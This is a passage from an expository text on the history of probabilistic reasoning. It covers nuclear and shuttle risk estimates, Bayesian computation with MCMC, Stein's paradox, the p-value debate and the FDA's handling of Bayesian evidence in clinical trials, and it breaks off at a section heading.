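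By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, American commercial reactors had accumulated very roughly 500 reactor-years of operation. At Rasmussen's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2.5%. At a rate of one per 1,000, it would have been 39%, so the accident is some evidence that his figure was too low. But he had studied only two reactors in detail, and neither was of Three Mile Island's design.

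Yet the accident restored the study's reputation, as NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts. Most regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks, operating disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and Three Mile Island involved all of them. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this finding. The study was therefore useful for deciding which dangers to work on, even though its total was unreliable, because a mistake that affects every branch of a tree equally does not change their order.

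Event trees also let engineers measure near misses. Suppose inspectors discover that one of the two pumps in the earlier example has been broken for a month. The chance of a pipe break during that month was 1 in 12,000, and the other pump would have failed one time in a hundred, so the chance of a core melt was 1 in 1.2 million, 100 times the usual risk for a month. In 1982 analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee applied this method to incidents at American reactors from 1969 to 1979. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times Rasmussen's rate for core melts. The nuclear industry's analysts disputed the method and obtained a much lower figure. But the two sides could argue about particular incidents, which they could not do with a record without accidents.

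The NRC's next large study examined five plants, and the agency says two outside groups reviewed the second draft. The NRC also says it now uses calculated risks together with engineering judgement. A plant's owner may, for example, use the calculated risks to argue for testing one part less often and another more often.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He observed that, at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

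One accident was enough to discredit the managers' figure. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, and 0.025% under the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The first chance is about 890 times the second, so even someone who had thought the managers' figure 99 times as probable as the engineers' should favour the engineers' by about 9 to 1 after the accident.

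Good evidence had also existed before the accident. A safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. He put the chance of failure at roughly 1 in 100 after allowing for better designs and special care. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle must be much more reliable. They were disputing the reference class but had no records from a better one.

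NASA's managers also misread the near misses. On earlier flights, hot gas had burnt into the rubber seals of the booster rockets. One seal had eroded by a third of its radius, which the managers called a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the damage showed that nobody understood what was happening. The managers treated each safe return as a reason to fly again, and he compared their confidence to that of someone who has survived the first shot in Russian roulette. A reactor engineer who found a broken pump would have raised the estimated risk.

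In 2011 NASA analysts estimated the risk of past shuttle flights using a detailed model that included what engineers had learned since. They put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 10 every time, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss would have been only 8%, so either the crews were lucky or the new estimate is somewhat high. Still, the engineers of 1986 had probably underestimated the risk, even though they seemed pessimistic compared with their managers.

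### Whose probability it is

In a 1990 article in *Science*, the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis argued that the probabilities in safety studies are degrees of belief. Engineers can use Bayes' theorem to combine records from other plants, their own tests and expert opinion. On this view, people should ask whether the experts' beliefs are coherent and whether the experts have used the available evidence, rather than ask for the "true" probability of a core melt.

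A frequentist can object that checking Rasmussen's beliefs for coherence would not have revealed that his range was too narrow. It is also unclear whose beliefs a regulator should use, since the owner of a plant and its neighbours may disagree. Apostolakis recognised that experts can be biased and wanted analysts to collect their opinions by careful, formal methods.

An expert's opinion is of little use to a regulator unless it comes with reasons that other people can check. Lewis and colleagues called WASH-1400 "inscrutable" because readers could hardly follow its calculations. Lewis's group could still show what was wrong with the control rod figure, because the study stated its two limits and how it had combined them. If Rasmussen's team had given one in a billion only as their belief, critics could only have disagreed and stated their own.

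### When the calculation itself is wrong

A very small calculated risk also depends on the calculation being right. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010, using the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

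P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if this argument were flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the total risk. That is 1,000 times the calculated risk, so making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

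Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because one form of lithium in the bomb added to the explosion when they had assumed it would not.

The weak point in applying the formula is estimating the risk if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in the argument does not make the collider dangerous, and someone who thought it almost certainly harmless regardless of the argument could put that risk at one in a billion too. The total would then stay at one in a billion. Ord and his colleagues therefore showed that nobody can justify a figure of one in a billion by the calculation alone, but not that the collider was dangerous.

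A second argument can lower the estimated risk. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years with more energy than the collider produces, and those bodies still exist. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. But if both arguments rely on the same theory, they are not independent, and an error in that theory could undermine both.

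### The climate panel's two scales

Ord and his colleagues included doubts about an argument in the final probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, reports such doubts separately. It rates how probable a result is on a likelihood scale, where "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. It rates how far to trust a finding on a confidence scale, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence depends on the quality and amount of evidence and on how well its different lines agree, so it is related to Keynes's idea of weight.

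In its 2021 report, for example, the panel judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 2.5 to 4°C, a range it called "likely" and held with high confidence. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found in 2009 that people gave phrases such as "very likely" much less extreme probabilities than the panel's definitions did, and that printing the numbers beside the words reduced the difference.

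The panel can also decline to give a probability, as it did in the same report for a sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100. It said, with low confidence, that it could not rule out such a rise under very high emissions, because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets collapse. Someone laying out a beach car park can reasonably ignore this warning, but an engineer choosing a site for a coastal nuclear power station can still use it, because nobody can move the station later and building it on higher ground may cost little.

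## How computing and shared methods eased the dispute

For decades after Savage published his axioms in 1954, most people who analysed data kept using frequentist methods. In *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, Efron (1986) gave four reasons. Fisher's methods supplied answers almost automatically. Frequentists gave more thought to choosing a model. They could also solve one part of a complicated problem separately, whereas a Bayesian needs a prior for everything unknown. Finally, scientists regarded frequentist methods as more objective.

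Bayesian methods were hard to use largely because of the divisor in Bayes' theorem, the overall probability of the data. To find it, we have to add up the prior times the likelihood over every possible value of the unknowns. *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022) begins its history of Bayesian computation with the one-dimensional integral that Bayes faced in 1763. The drug trial also has one unknown, and a simple formula gives a divisor of 1/13. But suppose the trial takes place at twelve clinics, and the researchers want to know each clinic's improvement rate, the average rate and how much the clinics vary. There are now fourteen unknowns. If a computer tries 100 values for each, it has to check 10²⁸ combinations, which would take over 300 billion years at a billion combinations a second.

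### Codebreakers and disputed essays

Bayesian methods still had some early successes. During the Second World War, Alan Turing used them at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, against the German navy's Enigma machine. To judge whether two messages came from overlapping settings of the machine, his team lined them up and counted matching letters. Unrelated messages match at about 1 letter in 26, while messages from overlapping settings match at about 1 in 17, the rate for ordinary naval German. Each match therefore multiplies the odds of an overlap by about 1.53, and each mismatch multiplies them by about 0.979. Sixteen matches in 200 letters would multiply the odds by about 17. The work remained secret for decades, so it did not improve the reputation of Bayesian methods during that time.

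Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried Bayesian methods on a large set of data that anyone could examine. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published the *Federalist* papers, essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison had written twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace counted common words, which depend little on an essay's subject. Hamilton used "upon" about 2.9 times per 1,000 words, and Madison about 0.16 times. If each use were independent, a 2,000-word essay without a single "upon" would be about 250 times as probable if Madison had written it. Word use actually varies more from essay to essay than independence implies, so Mosteller and Wallace used a model that gave less extreme odds.

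Mosteller and Wallace concluded from both a Bayesian and a conventional analysis that Madison had written all twelve disputed Federalist papers. Their closing advice, listed in the LessWrong post *remarks on bayesian studies from 1963*, was to try different priors and study how the results change.

### A random walk through the posterior

If we drew 10,000 values at random from the posterior for the drug's improvement rate, about 95.4% of them would exceed one half, and we could learn this by counting. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws such values when nobody can calculate the divisor. "Monte Carlo" refers to the random draws, and a Markov chain is a random walk in which each step depends only on the present position.

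The simplest version is the Metropolis algorithm, which repeats three steps:

1. Propose a new value of θ by taking a random step from the current one, for example up to 0.2 in either direction.
2. Divide the height of the posterior at the proposed value by its height at the current value.
3. If this ratio is at least 1, move to the proposed value. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay and count the current value again.

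In the drug trial, the posterior is proportional to θ⁹(1−θ)³. Suppose the walk starts at 0.5. To move with probability 0.36, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves if the number is below 0.36.

| Current θ | Proposed θ | Ratio | Random number | Next θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.64 | not needed | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.66 | not needed | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
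| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

The full posterior has a constant of 2,860 in front, but the algorithm never needs it. For the third move, the ratio is

(2,860 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1³) ÷ (2,860 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2³) = (0.9/0.8)⁹ × (0.1/0.2)³ = 0.36.

The constant appears above and below, so it cancels. It would cancel in the same way with fourteen unknowns, when nobody could calculate it.

Comparing 0.8 with 0.9 shows why the walk visits each value in the right proportion. The posterior is 2.77 times as high at 0.8 as at 0.9. The algorithm accepts every proposed move from 0.9 to 0.8, but only 36% of those from 0.8 to 0.9. If the walk is at 0.8 about 2.77 times as often as at 0.9, equal numbers of moves go each way, so the proportion stays the same. The same is true of every other pair of values, and a walk that can reach all of them eventually settles into these proportions.

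Analysts discard the early values, which depend on the starting point. Each remaining value is close to the one before, so 10,000 of them are less informative than 10,000 independent draws. If a posterior has two widely separated peaks, a walk may stay near one and never reach the other. Analysts therefore usually start several walks from different places and check that they agree, although agreement doesn't rule out a problem.

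### From Los Alamos to Stan

The physicist Nicholas Metropolis and his colleagues published the algorithm in 1953. They worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and were studying systems of interacting particles with hundreds of unknown coordinates. According to *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Robert and Casella, 2011), the laboratory's computer took four to five hours for a run of at most 80 rounds. In 1970 the statistician W. K. Hastings extended the algorithm to proposals that favour some directions over others, and presented it as a general tool for statistics. Few statisticians noticed, and a 1982 encyclopaedia of statistics had no entry for it.

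In 1984 the brothers Stuart and Donald Geman used a related method, which they named Gibbs sampling, to restore blurred and noisy images. The method changes one unknown at a time, drawing a new value from that unknown's distribution given the current values of all the others. In the trial at twelve clinics, we can easily draw the clinics' rates if we know their average and spread, and the average and spread if we know the rates. Gibbs sampling alternates between these steps, so we never have to draw all fourteen unknowns at once.

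In 1990 Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith convinced statisticians that this method worked for a wide range of problems, including models much like the one for the clinics. Robert and Casella, who heard Smith describe it in Quebec in 1989, later recalled the shock. They attribute the long delay to slow computers, unfamiliarity with Markov chains and doubts that the method was practical. By the early 1990s statisticians were solving many problems that had been impossible before. At a Royal Statistical Society meeting on the subject, Peter Clifford joked that Bayesians could no longer be recognised by their habit of meeting in isolated parts of Spain.

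Software then made MCMC available to people who could not have programmed it themselves. BUGS, which its developers presented in 1991, lets users describe a model and does the sampling for them. Stan, first released in 2012, uses a newer method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant values that it will probably still accept. *The Convergence of Markov chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2017) traces its history back to Metropolis.

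Bayesian methods spread gradually. Moore (1997), in *Bayes for Beginners?*, argued against teaching them in first courses, partly because surveys suggested that few people used them. By 2012 Efron estimated that a quarter of the papers in the applied statistics journal he edited used Bayes' theorem, mostly with conventional priors. Sewell and Arakkal (2026), in *bayesics*, searched biomedical articles from 1981 to 2025 for the phrase "credible interval". Its use rose sharply from about 2003, but "confidence interval" remained much more common. These counts are rough, since Bayesian papers don't always use the phrase.

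The software is also easy to misuse. Sewell and Arakkal ran a popular Stan-based package 500 times with its default settings. Between runs, the lower end of the credible interval varied three to four times as much as the error the package reported for the average. Users might therefore trust the ends of an interval more than they should.

MCMC removed the first of Efron's four obstacles for many problems. It let statisticians who had never accepted Savage's axioms use Bayesian methods because they worked, although it did not make anyone's prior more reasonable.

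### The priors inside frequentist procedures

Frequentists had meanwhile found that priors arise in their own theory. In 1950 the mathematician Abraham Wald compared procedures by the average loss their errors would cause under each possible truth. A procedure is admissible if no other does at least as well under every possible truth and better under at least one. Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, every admissible procedure is either one that a Bayesian with some prior would choose or a limit of such procedures.

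Neyman and Pearson's test of the drug, for example, rejects the null rate of 50% if at least ten of twelve patients improve. Ten improvements are 14.4 times as probable at a rate of 75% as at 50%, and nine are 4.8 times as probable. Suppose a Bayesian considers only these two rates, thinks both kinds of error equally bad and gives the 75% rate prior odds of 1 to 10. Ten improvements raise her odds above 1, to 1.44, but nine raise them to only 0.48. She therefore makes the same decision as the frequentist for every possible result.

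Bernardo (2011), in *Discussion of "Objective Priors"*, uses Wald's theorem to explain why Bayesian methods with conventional priors usually perform well by frequentist standards. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable prior exists, and a frequentist need not believe that prior. Admissibility is also a low standard. A Bayesian who was certain from the start that the drug's rate was 50% would estimate 50% whatever the data, and this procedure is admissible because nothing can beat it if the rate really is 50%.

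### Eighteen baseball players

In 1956 the American statistician Charles Stein proved that a standard frequentist procedure was inadmissible. Suppose we measure three or more unrelated quantities once each, with normally distributed errors of the same known size. The standard procedure estimates each quantity by its own measurement. Stein showed that another procedure has a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Statisticians call this Stein's paradox, because it seems absurd that measuring one thing could improve our estimate of something unrelated.

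Bradley Efron and Carl Morris illustrated the result in the 1970s with the batting averages of 18 baseball players. A batting average is roughly the share of a player's turns at bat that produce a hit. Efron and Morris used each player's first 45 turns in the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season.

The 18 early averages had a mean of 0.265. For a player of that ability, chance alone gives an average over 45 turns a variance of 0.265 × 0.735/45, or 0.00433. The squared distances of the 18 averages from their mean added up to 0.0825. Efron and Morris used a version of Stein's method that keeps only a fraction *c* of each player's distance from the mean:

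c = 1 − (18 − 3) × 0.00433/0.0825 = 0.21.

Roberto Clemente had the highest early average, 0.400. His new estimate was 0.265 + 0.21 × 0.135, or about 0.294. Thurman Munson's early average was 0.178, and his new estimate was 0.247. For the rest of the season, Clemente batted 0.346 and Munson 0.316. The new estimate was closer than the early average for 16 of the 18 players, and the total squared error of the early averages was about 3.5 times that of the new estimates.

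A Bayesian finds this unsurprising. If players' abilities follow a bell curve, someone with an extremely high early average has probably been lucky as well as good, so we should move his estimate towards the mean. How far depends on the prior, which we can estimate from the other players' averages, an approach called empirical Bayes. A frequentist can also accept the method, because Stein's guarantee does not depend on any prior.

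However, the guarantee covers only the total expected error. The estimate for a player as exceptional as Clemente may get worse while the group's estimates improve overall, and a manager negotiating his contract cares only about him. We also have to decide whose results to combine, which is the reference class problem again. Efron and Morris pointed out that the theorem would even let us add the proportion of imported cars in Chicago to the list of batting averages. The total expected error would still fall, but nobody would think we had learned anything about Clemente from the cars.

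Empirical Bayes is especially useful when researchers ask thousands of similar questions at once. Efron analysed a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. The most extreme gene had a standardised difference of 5.29 between the groups, but it was the most extreme of thousands partly by luck. Efron used the data from all the genes to estimate how much luck had contributed, and reduced the figure to 4.07. He estimated that the difference was close to zero for about 93% of the genes.

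### When the two kinds of interval agree

In large samples, frequentists and Bayesians often get nearly the same interval. When 900 of 1,200 patients improved, a uniform prior gave a 95% credible interval for the improvement rate of 72.5% to 77.4%, and the usual confidence interval was 72.6% to 77.4%. As the data accumulate, the likelihood becomes a narrow bell curve around the maximum likelihood estimate, and any smooth prior is almost flat across that range. The posterior therefore takes the shape of the likelihood, and its standard deviation matches the standard error a frequentist would report. Laplace found this for a single rate in 1812. Fienberg notes that von Mises, who thought a single event had no probability, rigorously proved a more general version.

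The result requires a correct model and a fixed number of unknowns, and it doesn't apply to a test of one exact value, as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox showed. The schools can still disagree in smaller samples. Efron returned to his 22 students, whose marks had given almost identical intervals for the correlation, and asked how much of the variation in the two marks a single combined score could capture. The best estimate was 79%, and the 90% credible interval with Jeffreys's prior was 68% to 89%.

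For the frequentist interval he used the bootstrap, a method he had introduced in 1979, which also depends on fast computers. He simulated 10,000 classes of 22 students from a model fitted to the real marks and calculated the same share for each. The share was above 79% in 58% of the simulations, so the method tends to overestimate, and he moved the interval down to 63%–88% to correct for this. He adds that Jeffreys's prior gives inaccurate confidence limits in most problems with several other unknowns. The conventional priors that Bernardo trusted therefore need to be checked case by case.

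### Bayesians who test their models

Frequentists learned to use priors, and Bayesians to test their assumptions. Box (1982), a British statistician working in Wisconsin, tried to reconcile the schools by studying how scientists work. In his account, they alternate between using a model to estimate things and asking whether the model is wrong. He recommended Bayes' theorem for estimation but thought scientists needed frequentist tests to check the model.

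Donald Rubin, a statistician at Harvard, described a way to combine Bayesian and frequentist methods in 1984. Suppose a Bayesian assumes that all twelve clinics, with 100 patients each, share one improvement rate. With a rate near 75%, the number of patients who improve should vary between clinics with a standard deviation of about 4.3, but the actual standard deviation is 8. To check her assumption, she draws a rate from her posterior, simulates twelve clinics with that rate, and repeats this many times. Only about one simulation in 10,000 varies as much as the real clinics, so she concludes that they don't share a rate and builds a better model.

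Her one in 10,000 is a kind of p-value. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014), Rubin still considered frequentist evaluations of Bayesian procedures relevant. Little's *Calibrated Bayes* (2006) had already developed this idea into a general approach. Little argued that statisticians should draw conclusions with Bayes' theorem but use frequentist methods to choose and check the model, so that their 95% intervals contain the truth about 95% of the time.

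Some Bayesians objected to checking models against data, arguing that a model expresses a person's beliefs and that data can't show those beliefs to be wrong. Gelman and Robert find it odd to call a model subjective and then treat it as beyond question. According to *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), Gelman and the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote a 2013 paper partly so that Bayesians would feel free to check their models. Gelman and Shalizi treated the prior as part of a model that can fail a test. This is a sensible way to do science, but it gives up de Finetti's view that a coherent probability can't be mistaken.

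### An agreement about performance

By the 2000s most statisticians had stopped arguing about what probability is. Little observed in 2006 that conferences had very few sessions on statistical philosophy. Efron uses whichever method seems better for the problem and thought statistics might be heading towards a "coalition government". Martin thinks statisticians' work has changed too. They used to advise scientists in person, but scientists now find methods online and want evidence that a method usually gives the right answer. He thinks almost everyone, including the Bayesians, has moved to the frequentist side on this point.

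*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) likewise explains both schools' interpretations of uncertainty without choosing between them. It recommends checks that either school can use, such as whether intervals contain the true value as often as they should and whether forecasts score well under proper scoring rules.

This agreement is useful, but people need many similar cases, or simulations in which they know the truth, to count how often a method is right. If an event can happen only once, they have to test the method on other events, which brings back the reference class problem.

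Little was uncomfortable with the truce, which he called "inferential schizophrenia". He argued that the two philosophies sometimes disagree even on simple problems, so statisticians must eventually decide which is right. Loredo (2012), an astronomer, quotes this passage in *On the future of astrostatistics*, along with Gelman's warning that clients credit a statistician's philosophy for work that depended on the statistician's skill. If Gelman is right, successful work by both schools is weak evidence for either philosophy.

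Lindley thought the methods called Bayesian in this truce were hardly Bayesian. In comments reproduced in the blog post *The Efron transition?* (2017), he complained that most statisticians knew only "a parody of the Bayesian argument", in which they add a vague prior to frequentist methods. He thought the reason to be a Bayesian was coherence, and that good performance in repeated use was irrelevant.

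Many Bayesians now choose priors to affect the result as little as possible. Mayo, objecting from the other side, questions what the posterior then means, since it expresses neither a frequency nor anyone's belief. Stephen Senn, a statistician who worked on drug trials, argued in a 2011 article that people who believe they are Bayesians are probably wrong. If someone changes the prior after seeing an absurd posterior, the first prior can't have expressed what they believed. Senn concluded that people rarely follow the theory they use to justify Bayesian methods, not that they should stop using them. Mayo and Senn both seem right about the theory, but a statistician who judges a method by its results can accept their objections and keep using Bayesian methods.

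The balance between the schools also varies by field. Wasserman (2008), in *Why isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, found frequentist thinking still dominant in statistics but Bayesian thinking more common in machine learning. Rubin said in his interview that research on cause and effect was still largely frequentist. A 1996 *British Medical Journal* editorial, which *The False Dilemma* (2008) quotes, found the most resistance to Bayesian methods in clinical trials and epidemiology, where frequentist methods had become established between the 1940s and the 1960s. Efron suggests that such differences arise partly because a small group of scientists exploring a question can agree on a prior, whereas scientists who have to persuade sceptics, as in drug approval, can defend a result more easily without one.

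### The argument over p-values

The most public dispute in recent years has been about p-values rather than the meaning of probability. In 2016 the American Statistical Association, after consulting statisticians with a wide range of views, published a statement on how people misuse p-values. Fisher, Neyman and Jeffreys could all have accepted its warnings that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, and that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy only on whether a p-value falls below a threshold.

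Statisticians found it harder to agree on what to do instead. In 2017 a group of 72 researchers, including Bayesians and frequentists, proposed lowering the usual threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. Suppose scientists run 1,100 tests, 100 of them on real effects, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 0.05 level. They will find 80 real effects and 50 false ones, so 38% of their discoveries will be false. At the 0.005 level, with the same sample sizes, they will find 50 real effects and 5 false ones, so 9% of their discoveries will be false. To detect 80 real effects again, they would need samples about 70% larger.

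A larger group replied that researchers should instead choose and justify a threshold for each study, much as Neyman and Pearson had recommended in 1933. In 2019 three statisticians wrote in an editorial in the association's journal that scientists should stop using the phrase "statistically significant." Over 800 people signed an article in *Nature* with a similar message. They objected to sorting results into two groups, because a p-value of 0.049 is almost the same evidence as one of 0.051, but they did not want to ban p-values. Mayo answered that without any threshold, no result would count as failing a test, and researchers could interpret weak results however they liked. In 2021 a task force appointed by the association's president defended p-values and significance tests as tools that make research more rigorous when used properly.

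Some defenders of p-values think that better teaching is enough. In *More on p-values etc etc etc* (2022), a blog discussion, one person compares p-values to scalpels, which surgeons learn to use safely. Another asks why frequentists had not managed to teach p-values properly in the century or so that they controlled journals, textbooks and university departments. Sewell and Arakkal suspect a cycle in which universities teach frequentist methods because editors and regulators expect them, and editors and regulators expect them because they learned them at university.

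## What regulators accept as Bayesian evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, so it has to judge evidence even while statisticians disagree about what a probability is. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress required companies to show that their drugs work through "adequate and well-controlled" investigations. The FDA has usually taken this to mean two successful trials, each with a one-sided type I error rate of at most 2.5%, so that a useless drug would pass both only about once in 1,600 attempts.

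Error rates suit a regulator. A company stands to make a lot of money from approval, so the regulator has good reason to distrust the company's opinion of its drug. A fixed limit on the error rate also lets both sides know beforehand which results will count. Because the FDA judges many trials, it faces the long run of decisions that Neyman and Pearson had in mind. But, as we saw with the 10,000 new drugs, the FDA can't work out from the limit alone what share of the drugs it approves are useless.

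### Medical devices went first

Makers of medical devices often change their products in small steps. If a company alters the coating on an artificial hip, it already has records of patients with the old coating. The hip works mechanically and in one place, so engineers can often predict what the change will do. But a small change to a drug's molecule can have effects throughout the body, so evidence about the older drug is less useful.

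The FDA's device centre began encouraging Bayesian trials in the late 1990s and published its final guidance on them in 2010. Under the guidance, companies could base a prior on data from earlier versions of a device or from studies abroad. The FDA preferred priors based on data over those based on opinion, and urged companies to agree on the prior with it before the trial. It also recommended simulating the trial to see how often a useless device would pass. The FDA would consider a higher type I error rate than usual if it trusted the earlier data, but it warned against priors so favourable that a device would almost pass before its trial began.

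### Eight cases against 162

The best-known Bayesian trial is Pfizer and BioNTech's 2020 trial of their Covid-19 vaccine. Half of the roughly 43,000 volunteers received the vaccine and half received a placebo, and the researchers counted how many in each group fell ill with Covid-19. Let θ be the probability that someone who fell ill had received the vaccine. If the vaccine had no effect, θ would be one half. If it prevented 30% of cases, there would be 70 cases in the vaccine group for every 100 in the placebo group, so θ would be 70/170, or 0.412. In general, the vaccine's efficacy is 1 − θ/(1−θ).

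The companies used a Beta(0.700102, 1) prior for θ, with a mean of 0.412. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that the two numbers in a beta prior act like counts of results already seen. This prior therefore carried less information than two observed cases would. Its middle 95% covered effects ranging from multiplying the risk of illness by 27 to preventing 99.5% of cases.

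By the final analysis, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group had fallen ill. Adding these counts to the prior gives a Beta(8.7, 163) posterior, apart from a tiny correction for how long the researchers had followed each group. The estimated efficacy was 95%, with a 95% credible interval of 90.3% to 97.6%. The FDA wanted to rule out efficacy of 30% or less, and the probability that efficacy exceeded 30% was above 99.99%.

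The prior had little effect on the conclusion. A sceptic who started with a Beta(50,50) prior, as if she had already seen 100 cases split evenly between the groups, would estimate the efficacy at only about 73%. She would still be practically certain that it exceeded 30%.

Before they saw the results, the companies decided to claim success only if the probability that efficacy exceeded 30% was above 98.6% at the final analysis, or above 99.5% at an earlier one. They chose these thresholds to keep the overall type I error rate below 2.5%. With the planned total of 164 cases, the final threshold allowed at most 53 in the vaccine group. If the true efficacy were only 30%, the chance of 53 or fewer would be about 1.2%, and the earlier analyses would add to the chance of a false claim of success. A frequentist could therefore accept the trial because of its error rate, without accepting the prior.

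The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Moderna's trial had used a conventional frequentist analysis. It recorded 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 94.1% (95% confidence interval 89.3% to 96.8%). With results this clear, the choice between Bayesian and frequentist analysis made no practical difference.

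### A trial that needed earlier data

The prior mattered much more for Rebyota, a treatment made from donated human stool. It is meant to prevent repeated infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. In the main trial, 126 of 177 patients (71%) who received Rebyota had no further infection within eight weeks, compared with 53 of 85 (62%) who received a placebo. A standard calculation gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.08, which would not have met the usual limit.

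But the company had planned to combine this trial with an earlier, smaller one, in which a single dose succeeded in about 67% of patients and a placebo in about 45%. The Bayesian model gave most weight to the new trial and borrowed some information from the old one. It estimated success rates of 70.6% for Rebyota and 57.5% for the placebo, with a 95% credible interval for the difference of 2.3 to 24.0 percentage points. The probability that Rebyota was better than the placebo was 99.1%. This passed the planned threshold of about 97.5%, but not a stricter one of 99.93% that would have made the trial comparable to two successful trials. The FDA's advisers voted 13 to 4 that the data showed Rebyota was effective, and the agency approved it in 2022. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, cites Rebyota as an example of borrowing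 from a previous trial.

The borrowed trial's main comparison, between two doses and a placebo, was not statistically significant, and the favourable result for one dose was a secondary finding. Someone who thought that result was partly luck would have reason to borrow less from it, which would weaken the case for Rebyota.

### Why strict error control cancels borrowing

Borrowing raises the type I error rate. The earlier test of a drug on thirty patients shows why. Its null hypothesis is a 50% improvement rate. With a uniform prior and a rule that requires a 95% posterior probability that the rate exceeds 50%, the drug passes only if at least twenty patients improve.

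Now suppose 16 of 20 patients improved in an earlier trial, and the researchers count each of them as a quarter of a new patient. This adds four improvements and one failure to the prior, so nineteen improvements are enough.

| Rule | Improvements needed | Type I error rate | Power if the true rate is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing, 95% required | 20 | 4.9% | 89.4% |
| Borrowing, 95% required | 19 | 10.0% | 94.9% |
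| Borrowing, 97% required | 20 | 4.9% | 89.4% |

If the regulator insists on a type I error rate below 5%, the researchers must raise the required probability to about 97%. The drug then needs twenty improvements again, and the extra power is lost. The earlier results are already known, so combining them with the new ones only moves the cut-off for the new trial. By Neyman and Pearson's theorem, no other rule with the same type I error rate has more power than the cut-off of twenty.

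Trials with a control group have a similar problem. If patients from outside the trial resemble its own controls, adding them can increase power without causing more errors. But strict error control requires the limit to hold even if the two groups differ, and this generally removes the gain. The statistician Annette Kopp-Schneider explained this difficulty at a European Medicines Agency meeting, summarised in the agency's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025). In her view, the real value of borrowing outside data is that it makes researchers state how similar they think the two sets of data are.

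One reply is that a regulator who trusts the earlier data should not demand strict control of the type I error rate. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek argued in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (March 2026) that this rate loses its meaning when there is substantial prior information, because it assumes that the drug has no effect, and the prior may already count against that assumption. The statistician Frank Harrell, as Ji reports, also objects to tying Bayesian decisions to type I error, because he thinks people deciding about a drug need a posterior probability instead.

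Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs that did well in earlier trials. Of these, 900 help 75% of patients, while the other 100 have only the null rate of 50%. With the cut-off of twenty, about 805 good drugs and 5 useless ones pass. With the cut-off of nineteen, about 854 good drugs and 10 useless ones pass. Most people would accept five more useless drugs in return for about 50 more good ones.

If the earlier trials were misleading and only 100 of the 1,000 drugs work, the lower cut-off lets through five or six more good drugs and about 46 more useless ones. A regulator therefore has a strong reason to care about type I error even when a company has a favourable prior, because the limit on that error protects patients if the prior is wrong. Whether to relax the limit depends on how much the regulator trusts the earlier evidence.

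People at the EMA workshop discussed a compromise called the average type I error, which averages the error rate over plausible situations instead of limiting it in every possible one. This allows borrowing, but researchers and regulators have to agree on which situations are plausible.

### What the FDA's 2026 draft asks for

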